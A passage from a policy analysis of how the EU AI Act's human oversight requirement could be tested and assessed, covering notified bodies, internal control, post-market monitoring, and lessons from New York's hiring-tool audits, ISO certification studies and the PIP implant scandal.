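Representative users are harder to find. EASA can assume that a pilot is qualified and trained on the equipment, because other rules cover licensing and training. The AI Act sets no comparable standard for overseers, so a provider should include people with little hiring experience in its trial unless its instructions for use exclude them from that role.

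The definition of error is the part of these tests that carries over least well to AI oversight. Flushing a line that is still connected to a patient is wrong whoever does it, but experienced recruiters can disagree about whether an applicant deserves an interview. Most device users also have to avoid making mistakes themselves, while a recruiter overseeing software has to notice its mistakes, often after a long run of correct results. EASA's scenarios come closest to this, since crews have to recognise and deal with a simulated failure, but a failure in an aeroplane often sets off an alert, whereas a wrong ranking of applicants looks the same as a right one.

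### Why a threshold for all sectors is harder to set

IEC 62366-1 covers medical devices of every kind, and CS 25.1302 covers nearly everything a crew uses on a flight deck. Neither has a numerical threshold. The drowsiness rule has one, but it covers only one function and uses one scale for every driver. Three examples are too few to prove a pattern, and the FDA and EASA have other reasons for avoiding numbers, but a narrow scope makes it easier to choose a figure.

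The oversight standard covers all sectors, so its scope is broader than that of the medical device, aviation or vehicle rules. Suppose it required overseers to catch 60% of errors. That might be reasonable for exam scoring if students can appeal and get a wrong mark corrected. It would be too low for a system that ranks emergency calls, where one missed error could kill someone within minutes. But a figure strict enough for emergency calls could be impossible for recruiters to reach.

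Sectors also differ in what they can count as an error. An examiner can mark a paper again and compare the two marks, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have done so. A committee for one sector could agree on a reference answer and measure how well people do the job without AI, whereas a committee for all sectors would have to repeat this work for each sector or choose a figure without knowing what it means in practice.

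A single pass mark can work across many products if people do the same thing with each of them. The EU's readability test for medicine leaflets uses one pass mark for all medicines because every reader has to find and understand information. It would therefore be much easier to set a common pass mark for instructions for use in the transparency standard than for catching errors in the oversight standard.

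A standard could avoid setting a common catch rate by comparing each system's total harm with and without oversight. But a bad tool would pass easily, because it leaves so much for people to correct. The standard would also need to limit the harm that remains, and that limit again depends on the sector.

The most practical solution is probably for the general standard to fix the test method and for annexes or separate standards to set the figures for each sector. The method would cover who takes part, how testers plant errors and what they must report. The first figures could be modest, as they were for drowsiness warnings, and rise as evidence accumulates. Until a sector had its own figure, the provider would have to choose one and justify it.

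## What providers and notified bodies can check

The maker of the ranking tool will assess its own product, because recruitment systems never go to a notified body. A company that sells face recognition may have to give a notified body access to its data, its test results and, as a last resort, its model. Both companies must meet Article 14, but only the face recognition company may face an outside assessor who can ask for better evidence.

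### Which systems go to a notified body

Article 43 sets the conformity assessment procedure for each group of systems. The 2026 amendment rewrote only the article's paragraph on regulated products. The full text of the amendment is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, exam scoring, credit and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
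| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied cited standards | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | Only under Annex VII |
| Biometric system without such standards, or with only part of them applied | Annex VII | Notified body |
| Biometric system under Annex VII for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions | Annex VII | Market surveillance authority, acting as notified body |
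| Medical devices, lifts, toys and other products in Section A of Annex I | The sector's own procedure, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |
| Vehicles, aircraft and machinery (Section B of Annex I) | Sectoral law only | Depends on the sector |

A recruitment provider can hire an auditor, but the auditor's report has no special legal status, and the provider must still carry out internal control. According to Recital 125, lawmakers limited the role of professional certifiers at first because they had experience of product safety but not of this sort of risk. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend Annex VII to recruitment and the other uses, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

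*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos et al., 2025) calls for mandatory independent audits, arguing that self-certification contradicts basic principles of independent oversight. Two of its nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a German testing company that could earn money from such audits. The paper is right that a company has little reason to look hard for faults in a product it wants to sell. But an independent auditor who only reads the company's file will learn no more about recruiters than the company did, so what the auditor does matters at least as much as the auditor's independence.

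### How a standard can remove the outside assessor

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out which procedures apply to which products. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks whether assessment bodies are competent. They explain that the provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body is compulsory only for the restricted part, according to the text of Article 43 on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

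Suppose a company sells a system that looks for banned fans at stadium gates, where two guards must confirm each match. If the rules applied today, the company would need a notified body, because EN 18286, the only standard cited so far, covers quality management and none of the requirements in Section 2. The company could assess itself once the Commission has cited standards for all of those requirements.

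If the clause on automation bias were weak, the company could then hold a workshop on the subject, record it and gain the presumption of conformity. It would also avoid a notified body that might have asked how many false matches the guards reject. A restriction on that clause would require a notified body to assess that point. For the ranking tool, the same restriction would remove the presumption, but the provider alone would still judge its evidence.

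### Internal control: the provider examines its own file

The procedure in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* is only four sentences long. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 and examines its technical documentation to assess whether the system complies with Section 2. It also verifies that the design process and the arrangements for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

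The provider checks human oversight by examining documentation that it wrote itself. If it ran a trial with recruiters, the documentation will include the results. Otherwise, it will contain the provider's own description of the override button. Annex VI does not require a new test, although Article 9 arguably requires testing earlier. Annex VI also does not bar staff who helped build the tool from carrying out the examination.

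The check against the design process is harder to satisfy with good writing alone. If a provider claims in the file that recruiters' habits shaped the display, it should have interview notes, early versions of the screen and a record of what changed. A provider that looks carefully for these records could discover that nobody spoke to a recruiter until the design was finished.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the file must contain. Point 2(e) requires an "assessment of the human oversight measures needed in accordance with Article 14", including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. Because of the word "needed", a provider could answer this point by explaining which measures the tool needs and why, without giving any evidence that they work.

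Point 2(g) is stricter about existing evidence. It covers the metrics used to measure compliance with the requirements in Section 2, along with test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". If the provider runs a seeded-error test and recruiters catch only two errors in ten, the report belongs in the file. But the entry covers only the testing procedures the provider used, so a provider that never tested recruiters has nothing to add. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid trials, because a bad result stays in the file, where an authority can find it.

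Point 4 requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. An assessor could therefore ask why the provider reported how fast the override works but not how often recruiters use it correctly.

Smaller companies may provide all this on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. If the form reduces point 2(e) to a few lines, even an outside assessor will start with very little information about oversight.

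### What Annex VII adds

A notified body starts with much the same documents but can ask for more. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not submitted the same application to another. That body then assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, and gives reasons for its decision on each.

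The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its work requires it. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. This restriction matters little for assessing human oversight, because an assessor cannot tell from a model's parameters whether a guard will reject a false match. The assessor needs a working copy of the product far more than the parameters. Annex VII does not explicitly mention such a copy, though the assessor could hardly run further tests without one.

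Point 4.4 contains the most useful power for checking oversight. The notified body may require the provider to supply further evidence or run further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". These tests concern compliance with Section 2, which includes Article 14, and the wording does not exclude trials with people. A notified body could ask the stadium company to show guards several hundred matches, some of them false, and count their mistakes.

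Read literally, however, the notified body's duty to run tests applies only if the provider has already run some. The notified body could have to run a better trial if the provider's was poor, but if the provider ran none, it would have only a power it could choose not to use. A strict assessor could argue that the duty still applies, because a notified body cannot be satisfied with tests that were never run. A lenient one could rely on the words "as appropriate" to accept a written argument instead.

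If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which may include conditions for its validity. These conditions could arguably limit the certificate to the workload in the trial, for example sixty matches an hour. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they require a new assessment. The notified body also carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again. Annex VII gives it the right to enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, but not the stadium.

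### Five checks on the ranking tool

An assessor of the ranking tool could check human oversight in at least five ways. The costs below are rough.

1. Read the file, which takes about a day. The assessor can see whether the provider identified automation bias as a risk, what it did about it, and whether it tested the result.
2. Inspect the interface, which takes an hour or two. This could reveal that everyone below tenth place is on a second page, or that the tool shows a score without any reasons.
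3. Operate the override, which takes an afternoon. The assessor changes rejections into invitations and checks that the right emails go out.
4. Repeat the provider's user study with new recruiters. This costs about €15,000 for fifty recruiters, or €3,000 for ten.
5. Commission a new study, which costs at least another €15,000 plus several weeks to choose errors and prepare applications.

The cheaper checks are better at finding bad tools than at confirming good ones. If the override fails, no trial is necessary.

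Even a small repeat of the provider's study is useful. Suppose the provider reports that recruiters catch 60% of errors, and the assessor gives ten recruiters ten planted errors each. If the true figure is 60% and each recruiter's results are moderately correlated, the repeat will usually give a figure between 44% and 76%. It can't confirm the provider's claim precisely, but a result of 35% would be hard to explain by chance. The assessor could save money by first asking for the raw data, which might show that the provider had left out its worst recruiters.

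A repeat also has the original study's faults. If the provider planted only obvious errors, new recruiters will find them just as easily. A new study takes more work because the assessor has to choose the errors, the recruiters and the pace. If the tool has a forced-error mode like the one in AESIA's *Human oversight guideline*, the assessor can use it to produce some of the errors, but only of the kinds the provider chose to include.

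Under internal control, the provider may carry out all five checks but must carry out only the first. It is best placed to do the others because it already has the software, the test data and customers who employ recruiters. If the Commission moved recruitment to Annex VII, a notified body would have to read the file and could require or carry out any of the other checks. It would have a clear duty to run its own tests only if it found the provider's tests unsatisfactory.

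A separate draft standard, prEN 18285, could make this less dependent on the individual assessor. According to VDE, it will set out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each requirement of the Act. Notified bodies will have a good reason to ask for results from a trial with overseers if the entry for Article 14 includes them, but providers will have a good reason to refuse if it lists only design documents and training material.

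### Number, competence and independence of notified bodies

There is little public evidence on notified bodies' capacity. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mention delays in setting up conformity assessment, but not how many notified bodies were ready or how many the EU needs. Demand is also uncertain because it depends partly on standards. If the Commission cites the standards for Section 2 before December 2027, many biometric providers can avoid notified bodies. Otherwise, all of them will need one at about the same time.

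For regulated products, the amendment relies on existing notified bodies. A body that already assesses medical devices, for instance, may assess their AI under the Act if it has shown that it meets certain rules on independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A recital describes this power as lasting 18 months, which would end it about six months before the high-risk rules apply to regulated products. The article sets only the deadline for applying, so bodies with a pending application may be able to continue. The EU should settle whether they can well before August 2028, when manufacturers will need them.

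The amendment also introduced a list of codes that define what each notified body is competent to assess. The codes cover the product law, the type of biometric system and the underlying technology, such as models that process images or text, and one includes agentic AI. None concerns human factors or user studies. A body could therefore be designated for remote biometric identification and image models without employing anyone who has run the kind of experiment that Langer and colleagues describe.

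Accreditation does not clearly fill this gap. Jacobs and colleagues report that the association of European accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, for work under Annex VII, and they agree because Annex VII requires assessors to examine both the organisation and the product. The reason is sound, but an assessor who can examine a product's documentation may not know how to recruit fifty guards and plant false matches. A notified body could buy that expertise from a university or a usability laboratory, as long as it has someone who can judge the work.

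Independence is harder to assess. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, and Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this kind of contractual relationship. The Act forbids notified bodies from having interests in the systems they assess, but a body that requires a €15,000 trial from every client could still lose business to one that requires only a memo. There is little evidence of how notified bodies behave in practice under the Act, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

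The amendment changes this relationship for a small group of systems. Where an AI system needs third-party assessment and comes under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, the Commission is responsible for the assessment. It must delegate the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and it can withdraw the delegation if the work is inadequate. The provider still pays but no longer chooses the assessor. This seems a better model, though it would mainly affect biometric systems, because regulated products are largely outside the AI Office's remit and other Annex III uses do not require a notified body.

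### Do sectoral procedures suit AI?

Manufacturers of regulated products follow their sector's procedure, and Jacobs and colleagues argue that many of these procedures suit AI poorly. Most were written for products without it. Some involve examining a sample product or checking production, but not auditing the manufacturer's quality management system. That may be enough for a pressure vessel, but an AI system can change through further training or behave in ways that a single inspection does not reveal. An assessor therefore also needs to know how the company monitors the system and responds to problems.

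The original Act added its powers over data, tests and models to the sectoral procedures, but not its assessment of quality management. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment would have added the quality assessment but removed the power to test, which Jacobs and colleagues criticised as replacing one weakness with its opposite. After their article went to press, lawmakers agreed on a final text that requires both quality assessment and testing, and adds periodic audits, so the strongest part of the criticism no longer applies.

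A product's AI is high-risk only if the sectoral law requires a third-party assessment of the product. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from such assessment, even in classes that otherwise require it. AI in those devices is therefore also exempt from Article 14's human oversight requirements, and no assessor has to check whether a doctor can oversee it.

Some manufacturers can also avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, provided these cover all the requirements in Section 2 of the AI Act. Under the amended article, they keep this option even if their product has a high-risk AI component. The added points of Annex VII also apply to regulated products, but several of those points assign tasks to a notified body, and the article does not specify who performs them when no notified body is involved.

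Sectoral assessment may have an advantage for human oversight. Notified bodies for medical devices already review how manufacturers deal with use errors, often using evidence from trials with nurses or doctors. They may be better prepared to assess a doctor's oversight of diagnostic software than a new biometric specialist is to assess a guard's oversight of face recognition. They would still have to learn to test whether users notice the software's errors.

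### What the employer decides after the sale

Neither the provider nor a notified body can assess the recruiter who will use the ranking tool. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, says that providers must supply the basic tools for oversight and deployers must assign the people.

Suppose two employers buy the same tool and each receives 400 applications. The first gives its recruiter two minutes per file and lets them override the ranking freely. The second gives its recruiter fifteen seconds per file and requires a manager's approval for each override. The tool's documentation and declaration of conformity are the same in both cases, but only the first employer is likely to get much oversight from its recruiter.

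A provider can test the tool at a stated pace and make that pace a condition of proper use. Deployers must follow the instructions, but Article 26 also leaves them free to organise their own resources when they implement oversight measures. The better reading is that an employer may choose how to carry out a measure but may not make it ineffective, though an employer could argue that this freedom includes deciding how much time recruiters get. If the tool depends on someone reading each file, allowing only fifteen seconds per file would make the measure ineffective.

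The Act does not require the employer to prove, before using the tool, that its recruiters have enough time. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes organisations that offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart can show who is responsible for the recruiter, but not the recruiter's workload or whether anyone welcomes an override. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 26, and it could use them to say what evidence a deployer should keep.

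### Monitoring by the provider

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. Jacobs and colleagues explain that this monitoring should let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with Section 2. Section 2 includes Article 14, so a provider that monitors only the ranking's accuracy fulfils only part of the duty.

Logs that record each recommendation and each final decision could provide an upper limit on the share of the tool's errors that recruiters correct. Suppose the tool makes 10,000 recommendations at one employer and 5% of them are wrong, as in the provider's tests. If recruiters override 100 recommendations, they can have corrected at most 100 of the 500 errors, or 20%. In general, the share corrected cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate.

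A high override rate does not show that recruiters catch the tool's errors, because they might change 500 correct recommendations and leave every error in place. The calculation also assumes that the tool is wrong about as often at this employer as it was in testing. Adding fictional applicants with known correct recommendations to the real list would measure more directly what share of errors recruiters catch.

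The provider may not receive this information. The employer keeps the logs under its control and has to inform the provider only "where relevant". The employer has little reason to report that its recruiters ignore the files, and the provider has little reason to ask for figures that could cast doubt on its own assessment. A contract could require both sides to share override rates and review times monthly, with safeguards for applicants' data.

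The law leaves the choice of measures largely open. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, but the 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for it. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to recruitment. The European Parliament and Council wanted providers to be able to adapt monitoring to their organisation. Even a voluntary template could help if it included a line for the share of planted errors that overseers catch, because a provider would then need a reason to leave it blank.

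Under Annex VII, a notified body can examine the monitoring arrangements when it audits the quality management system. Berendt and colleagues recommend periodic re-auditing more widely, because updates and new working conditions can change how a system behaves. Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control has no follow-up audit. A substantial modification to the ranking tool requires a new assessment, but an employer's decision to halve its recruiting staff does not, because it leaves the tool unchanged.

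### Market surveillance

Market surveillance authorities can examine the tool and the people who use it. Deployers must cooperate with them, so an authority could compare logs from several employers, interview recruiters about their workload, and ask the provider for its test reports. This would be much better evidence of actual oversight than anything in the original assessment. But the authority has to choose that tool from all the high-risk systems on sale, and rejected applicants who might complain usually can't tell whether the recruiter read their file.

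For some tools, the 2026 amendment divides this task between two authorities. If the company that makes the ranking tool also makes the general-purpose AI model behind it, the AI Office has exclusive authority over the provider and can examine the screen and the provider's tests. The office can inspect premises, question staff, order access to the system and appoint independent experts, who could presumably run a user trial. An employer that only buys the tool remains under the national authority, which can examine the recruiter's training and workload.

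The two authorities must cooperate, and a national authority that suspects an infringement by the provider can ask the AI Office to investigate. The office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and a vacancy may be filled before then.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. If the documents are insufficient, Article 77(3) lets them ask that authority to organise testing of the system "through technical means". Such testing could check whether the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. It is doubtful that it also covers a trial of recruiters, so an equality body may be unable to get a test of whether they correct the ranking.

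## Whether documented compliance shows real oversight

If the oversight standard consists mostly of process and information requirements, a provider can meet all of them and still sell a ranking tool even if recruiters approve whatever it recommends. Such a standard could be worse than none, because the presumption of conformity protects the provider from an authority that doubts the oversight.

The Commission's review of standards, which the European Ombudsman found to be substantive, could keep a flawed standard from being cited. But some critics think the problem is more fundamental than the wording of a clause.

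### Critics of oversight on paper

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen require that people keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven provides a standard for deciding whether human involvement is meaningful in a particular case.

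Green then compared what these policies require of people with research on how people behave, and concluded that people cannot reliably meet those requirements. London police officers using live face recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. When US judges departed from the advice of risk-scoring software, they often did so to detain defendants it had recommended releasing.

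According to Green, oversight rules also make bad software look acceptable and shift the blame to the people operating it. When police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong face recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief did too, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If the ranking tool excluded good applicants, its provider could likewise blame the recruiter for not using the override button.

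Green wants agencies to assume that human oversight does not work until an experiment shows that it does. Agencies would test the software with members of the public, then with the professionals who will use it, and adopt it only if the tests showed that people could oversee it. None of the policies Green examined required such a test.

Green's evidence supports the demand for testing more strongly than it supports the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in one Pennsylvania county overrode many of their software's errors. The article also deals with government algorithms and the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Under the final Act, a high-risk system must also meet requirements on accuracy and data, so a provider cannot legally use human oversight to excuse a poor tool. But Article 14 does not expressly require a trial with overseers.

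Berendt and colleagues object to self-assessment and criticise most standards for a "static audit logic", meaning a single check before deployment that pays little attention to where people will use the system. They argue that outsiders have found harms that companies' and agencies' own checks missed. One example is Rotterdam's welfare fraud system, which disproportionately targeted people on low incomes.

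They overstate another of their examples, writing that the software company Workday's screening system was "conditionally certified" to have had a disparate impact by race, age and disability. The source they cite reports only that a US court conditionally certified an age discrimination claim. That is a preliminary step that lets people bring a claim together, not a finding that the software discriminated. The Rotterdam case still supports their argument, but it cannot show how often internal checks fail.

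The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that without clear metrics, human oversight could become "a mere procedural formality". It describes several cases where this seems to have happened. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide how much support unemployed people should get. Advisers could change its classifications, but they had too much work and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

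An assessor who checked only whether staff had the power to intervene could have passed both systems. The systems might also have passed a trial before sale, because the organisations using them set the workload and the targets. These cases are therefore good evidence against relying on a named overseer, but they do not show that a performance requirement for providers would have been enough. The paper also carries a disclaimer that it does not imply a policy position of the EDPS, so it is weaker support for the critics than its publisher's name suggests.

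### New York's bias audits

New York City already has something close to the independent audits that Berendt and colleagues want. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tools.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor reports an "impact ratio", each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies with the law if it publishes the figure, though it may be breaking discrimination law.

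In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each search. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or "substantially assist" it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether it breaks the law. An employer could avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters give other factors more weight than the tool's score, and applicants would have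 no way to check.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Most reports used data from real applicants, but 16% used test data, and some of these audits relied on invented applicants with randomly generated scores. An impact ratio calculated from random scores gives no information about the tool. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

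In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.9. But if the tool also assessed 30 people whose sex is unknown, and all 30 were women it rejected, the women's rate would fall to 45 out of 130 and their ratio to 0.69. If all 30 were women it selected, the ratio would be 1.15. Using the assumption that the unknown applicants were all rejected, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

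One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its checks, even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

Enforcement has not made up for these weaknesses. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", partly because of poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews.

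The scope problem is smaller in the EU because Annex III names recruitment systems and the main duties fall on the provider, but the audit problem is almost the same. New York requires an independent auditor and a specific calculation, yet companies can still comply with a meaningless number. A European clause could produce equally useless results if it required a trial with overseers but did not specify who takes part or which errors they have to find.

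The audits may also leave out recruiters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. The audits therefore provide evidence about documented compliance in general, but very little about human oversight.

### Do certified management systems change anything?

Companies have used certified management systems for decades, so researchers can compare those companies with ones that have none. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities subject to air pollution law. Facilities certified to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, after allowing for past emissions and violations. ISO 14001 requires a management system but sets no emission limits,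 so this is evidence that a process standard can improve results.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, were more likely to survive, and their sales and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. So a quality system's benefits may not extend far beyond what it is designed to manage, which is a reason for caution about relying on EN 18286 for human oversight.

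The averages also hide large differences. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, examined nine certified organisations and found a good deal of ceremonial behaviour, meant to show auditors that the organisation followed the standard. Nine cases are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that an outsider cannot tell from a certificate alone whether a particular company has changed its practices.

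These studies are reasonable evidence that process standards do more than produce paperwork. But companies choose whether to seek certification, and those that do may already be better run, which statistical controls can only partly correct for. The researchers also had emissions and sales figures to compare with the certificates. A similar study of the oversight standard would need providers or employers to record how many errors their overseers catch.

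An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make outside checks more reliable. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

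This supports the call for independent assessors, but only if they have something to measure and someone checks their measurements. A notified body that only reads a provider's account of its workshops has made no measurement that a second assessor could repeat.

### The PIP breast implants

In the EU's best-known failure of a certified quality system, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that assessed the company's quality system, made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 but never examined the implants or PIP's business records. By the time the French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants.

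A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that the manufacturer of her breast implants had used unapproved silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to take the necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply, but an assessor that examines only the quality system may never find such evidence.

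The EU has since tightened the rules. Under the Medical Device Regulation, notified bodies must make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and test samples of their products.

The PIP case is strong evidence that a certified quality system can exist alongside a dangerous product. It is a less exact precedent for human oversight, because PIP deceived its assessor and the implants did not match the documents. A tool that ranks job applicants could match its documents perfectly while recruiters invite the top ten every time. Comparing the product with its documents would have exposed PIP but would not reveal this problem, so an assessor would have to watch people use the tool.

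### Human review as a formality in data protection law

EU data protection law dealt with token oversight before AI law did. Green points out that, on a literal reading, an organisation could avoid the General Data Protection Regulation's restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each decision without thinking. European data protection authorities rejected that reading early on and said in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture".

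Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises one example of the more detailed guidance that has followed, under which human assessors should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. A conformity assessor could check this in a trial by putting decisive information in an applicant's covering letter, which the ranking tool does not process.

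Courts have also questioned companies' descriptions of their procedures. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated.

The drivers won partly because Uber had to show that the review was real. The AI Act instead presumes that a provider complies if it follows a cited standard. The Dutch case shows that courts can recognise nominal oversight, but this presumption may make it harder for a market surveillance authority to do the same. Also, nobody examined the review until the drivers had lost their accounts and gone to court.

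Nobody can tell good oversight from rubber-stamping by how often people agree with software, unless they also know how often the software is wrong. The EDPS paper cites an outside audit which found that police officers followed 95% of the recommendations from VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The officers may have stopped thinking for themselves, or the software may usually have been right.

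### What process standards have in their favour

Documents make later enforcement and liability possible. If the provider names the recruiter's review as the main safeguard in the ranking tool's risk file, an authority can compare that claim with the logs, and the provider cannot later deny relying on recruiters. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, also lets courts order software makers to disclose evidence. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for failing to get a job.

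This is a good answer to the claim that paperwork is worthless, but documents can also protect the provider that wrote them. If the instructions tell recruiters to open every file, the provider can blame a recruiter who did not, much as the companies in Detroit blamed the police. Whether documentation helps an authority or the provider depends largely on whether it contains results. A record showing that recruiters missed six in ten errors would be far more useful in court than the minutes of a workshop on automation bias.

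Another argument for process standards is that oversight differs too much between sectors for one rule to fit them all. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, says oversight should suit the context and be proportionate to the risk. Yet it includes error detection rates, measured reaction times and regular exercises with planted anomalies, in which the organisation records how accurately its staff respond. It sets no pass marks, and the EDPS says the checklist is not meant for formal compliance assessment.

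Differences between sectors explain why a general standard might have no common threshold, but they don't justify requiring no measurement. The checklist format is also weak because an institution can tick the box for having an error detection target without anyone asking what the target is or whether staff reach it.

The best argument for process standards is that a threshold adopted too early might lock in the wrong measure, and the evidence supports it. New York chose a ratio that is easy to calculate, and auditors can produce it from random numbers. Some regulators treat constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding, so a committee might be tempted to require a minimum override rate. But as Green notes, people often override algorithms when they should not. Recruiters could meet such a minimum by rejecting good recommendations.

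The argument works against setting a fixed pass mark for every system in 2027, but not against a requirement to test overseers by a common method and report what they missed. Without those results, the committee would know no more about the right threshold when it revised the standard than it does now, and could postpone the decision indefinitely. The method would need to be strict to avoid the problem in New York, where the law requires a figure but leaves too much of the testing to the auditor.

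The remaining objection is that compulsory trials would burden small firms. A three-person start-up may not have €15,000 for a trial with fifty recruiters, or anyone who knows how to run one. Large competitors could easily afford one, so the rule might reduce competition without making the market leader's tool any safer. But paperwork also burdens small firms, and large companies already have departments to produce it.

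This objection explains why standards committees avoid trials, but it does not make documents better evidence of oversight. Applicants are no better protected when the provider is small. The objection does justify letting small firms start with trials of ten recruiters, or having public bodies prepare test applications that several providers can share. A provider with a small sample could say so in its instructions for use, and employers could consider this before buying the tool.
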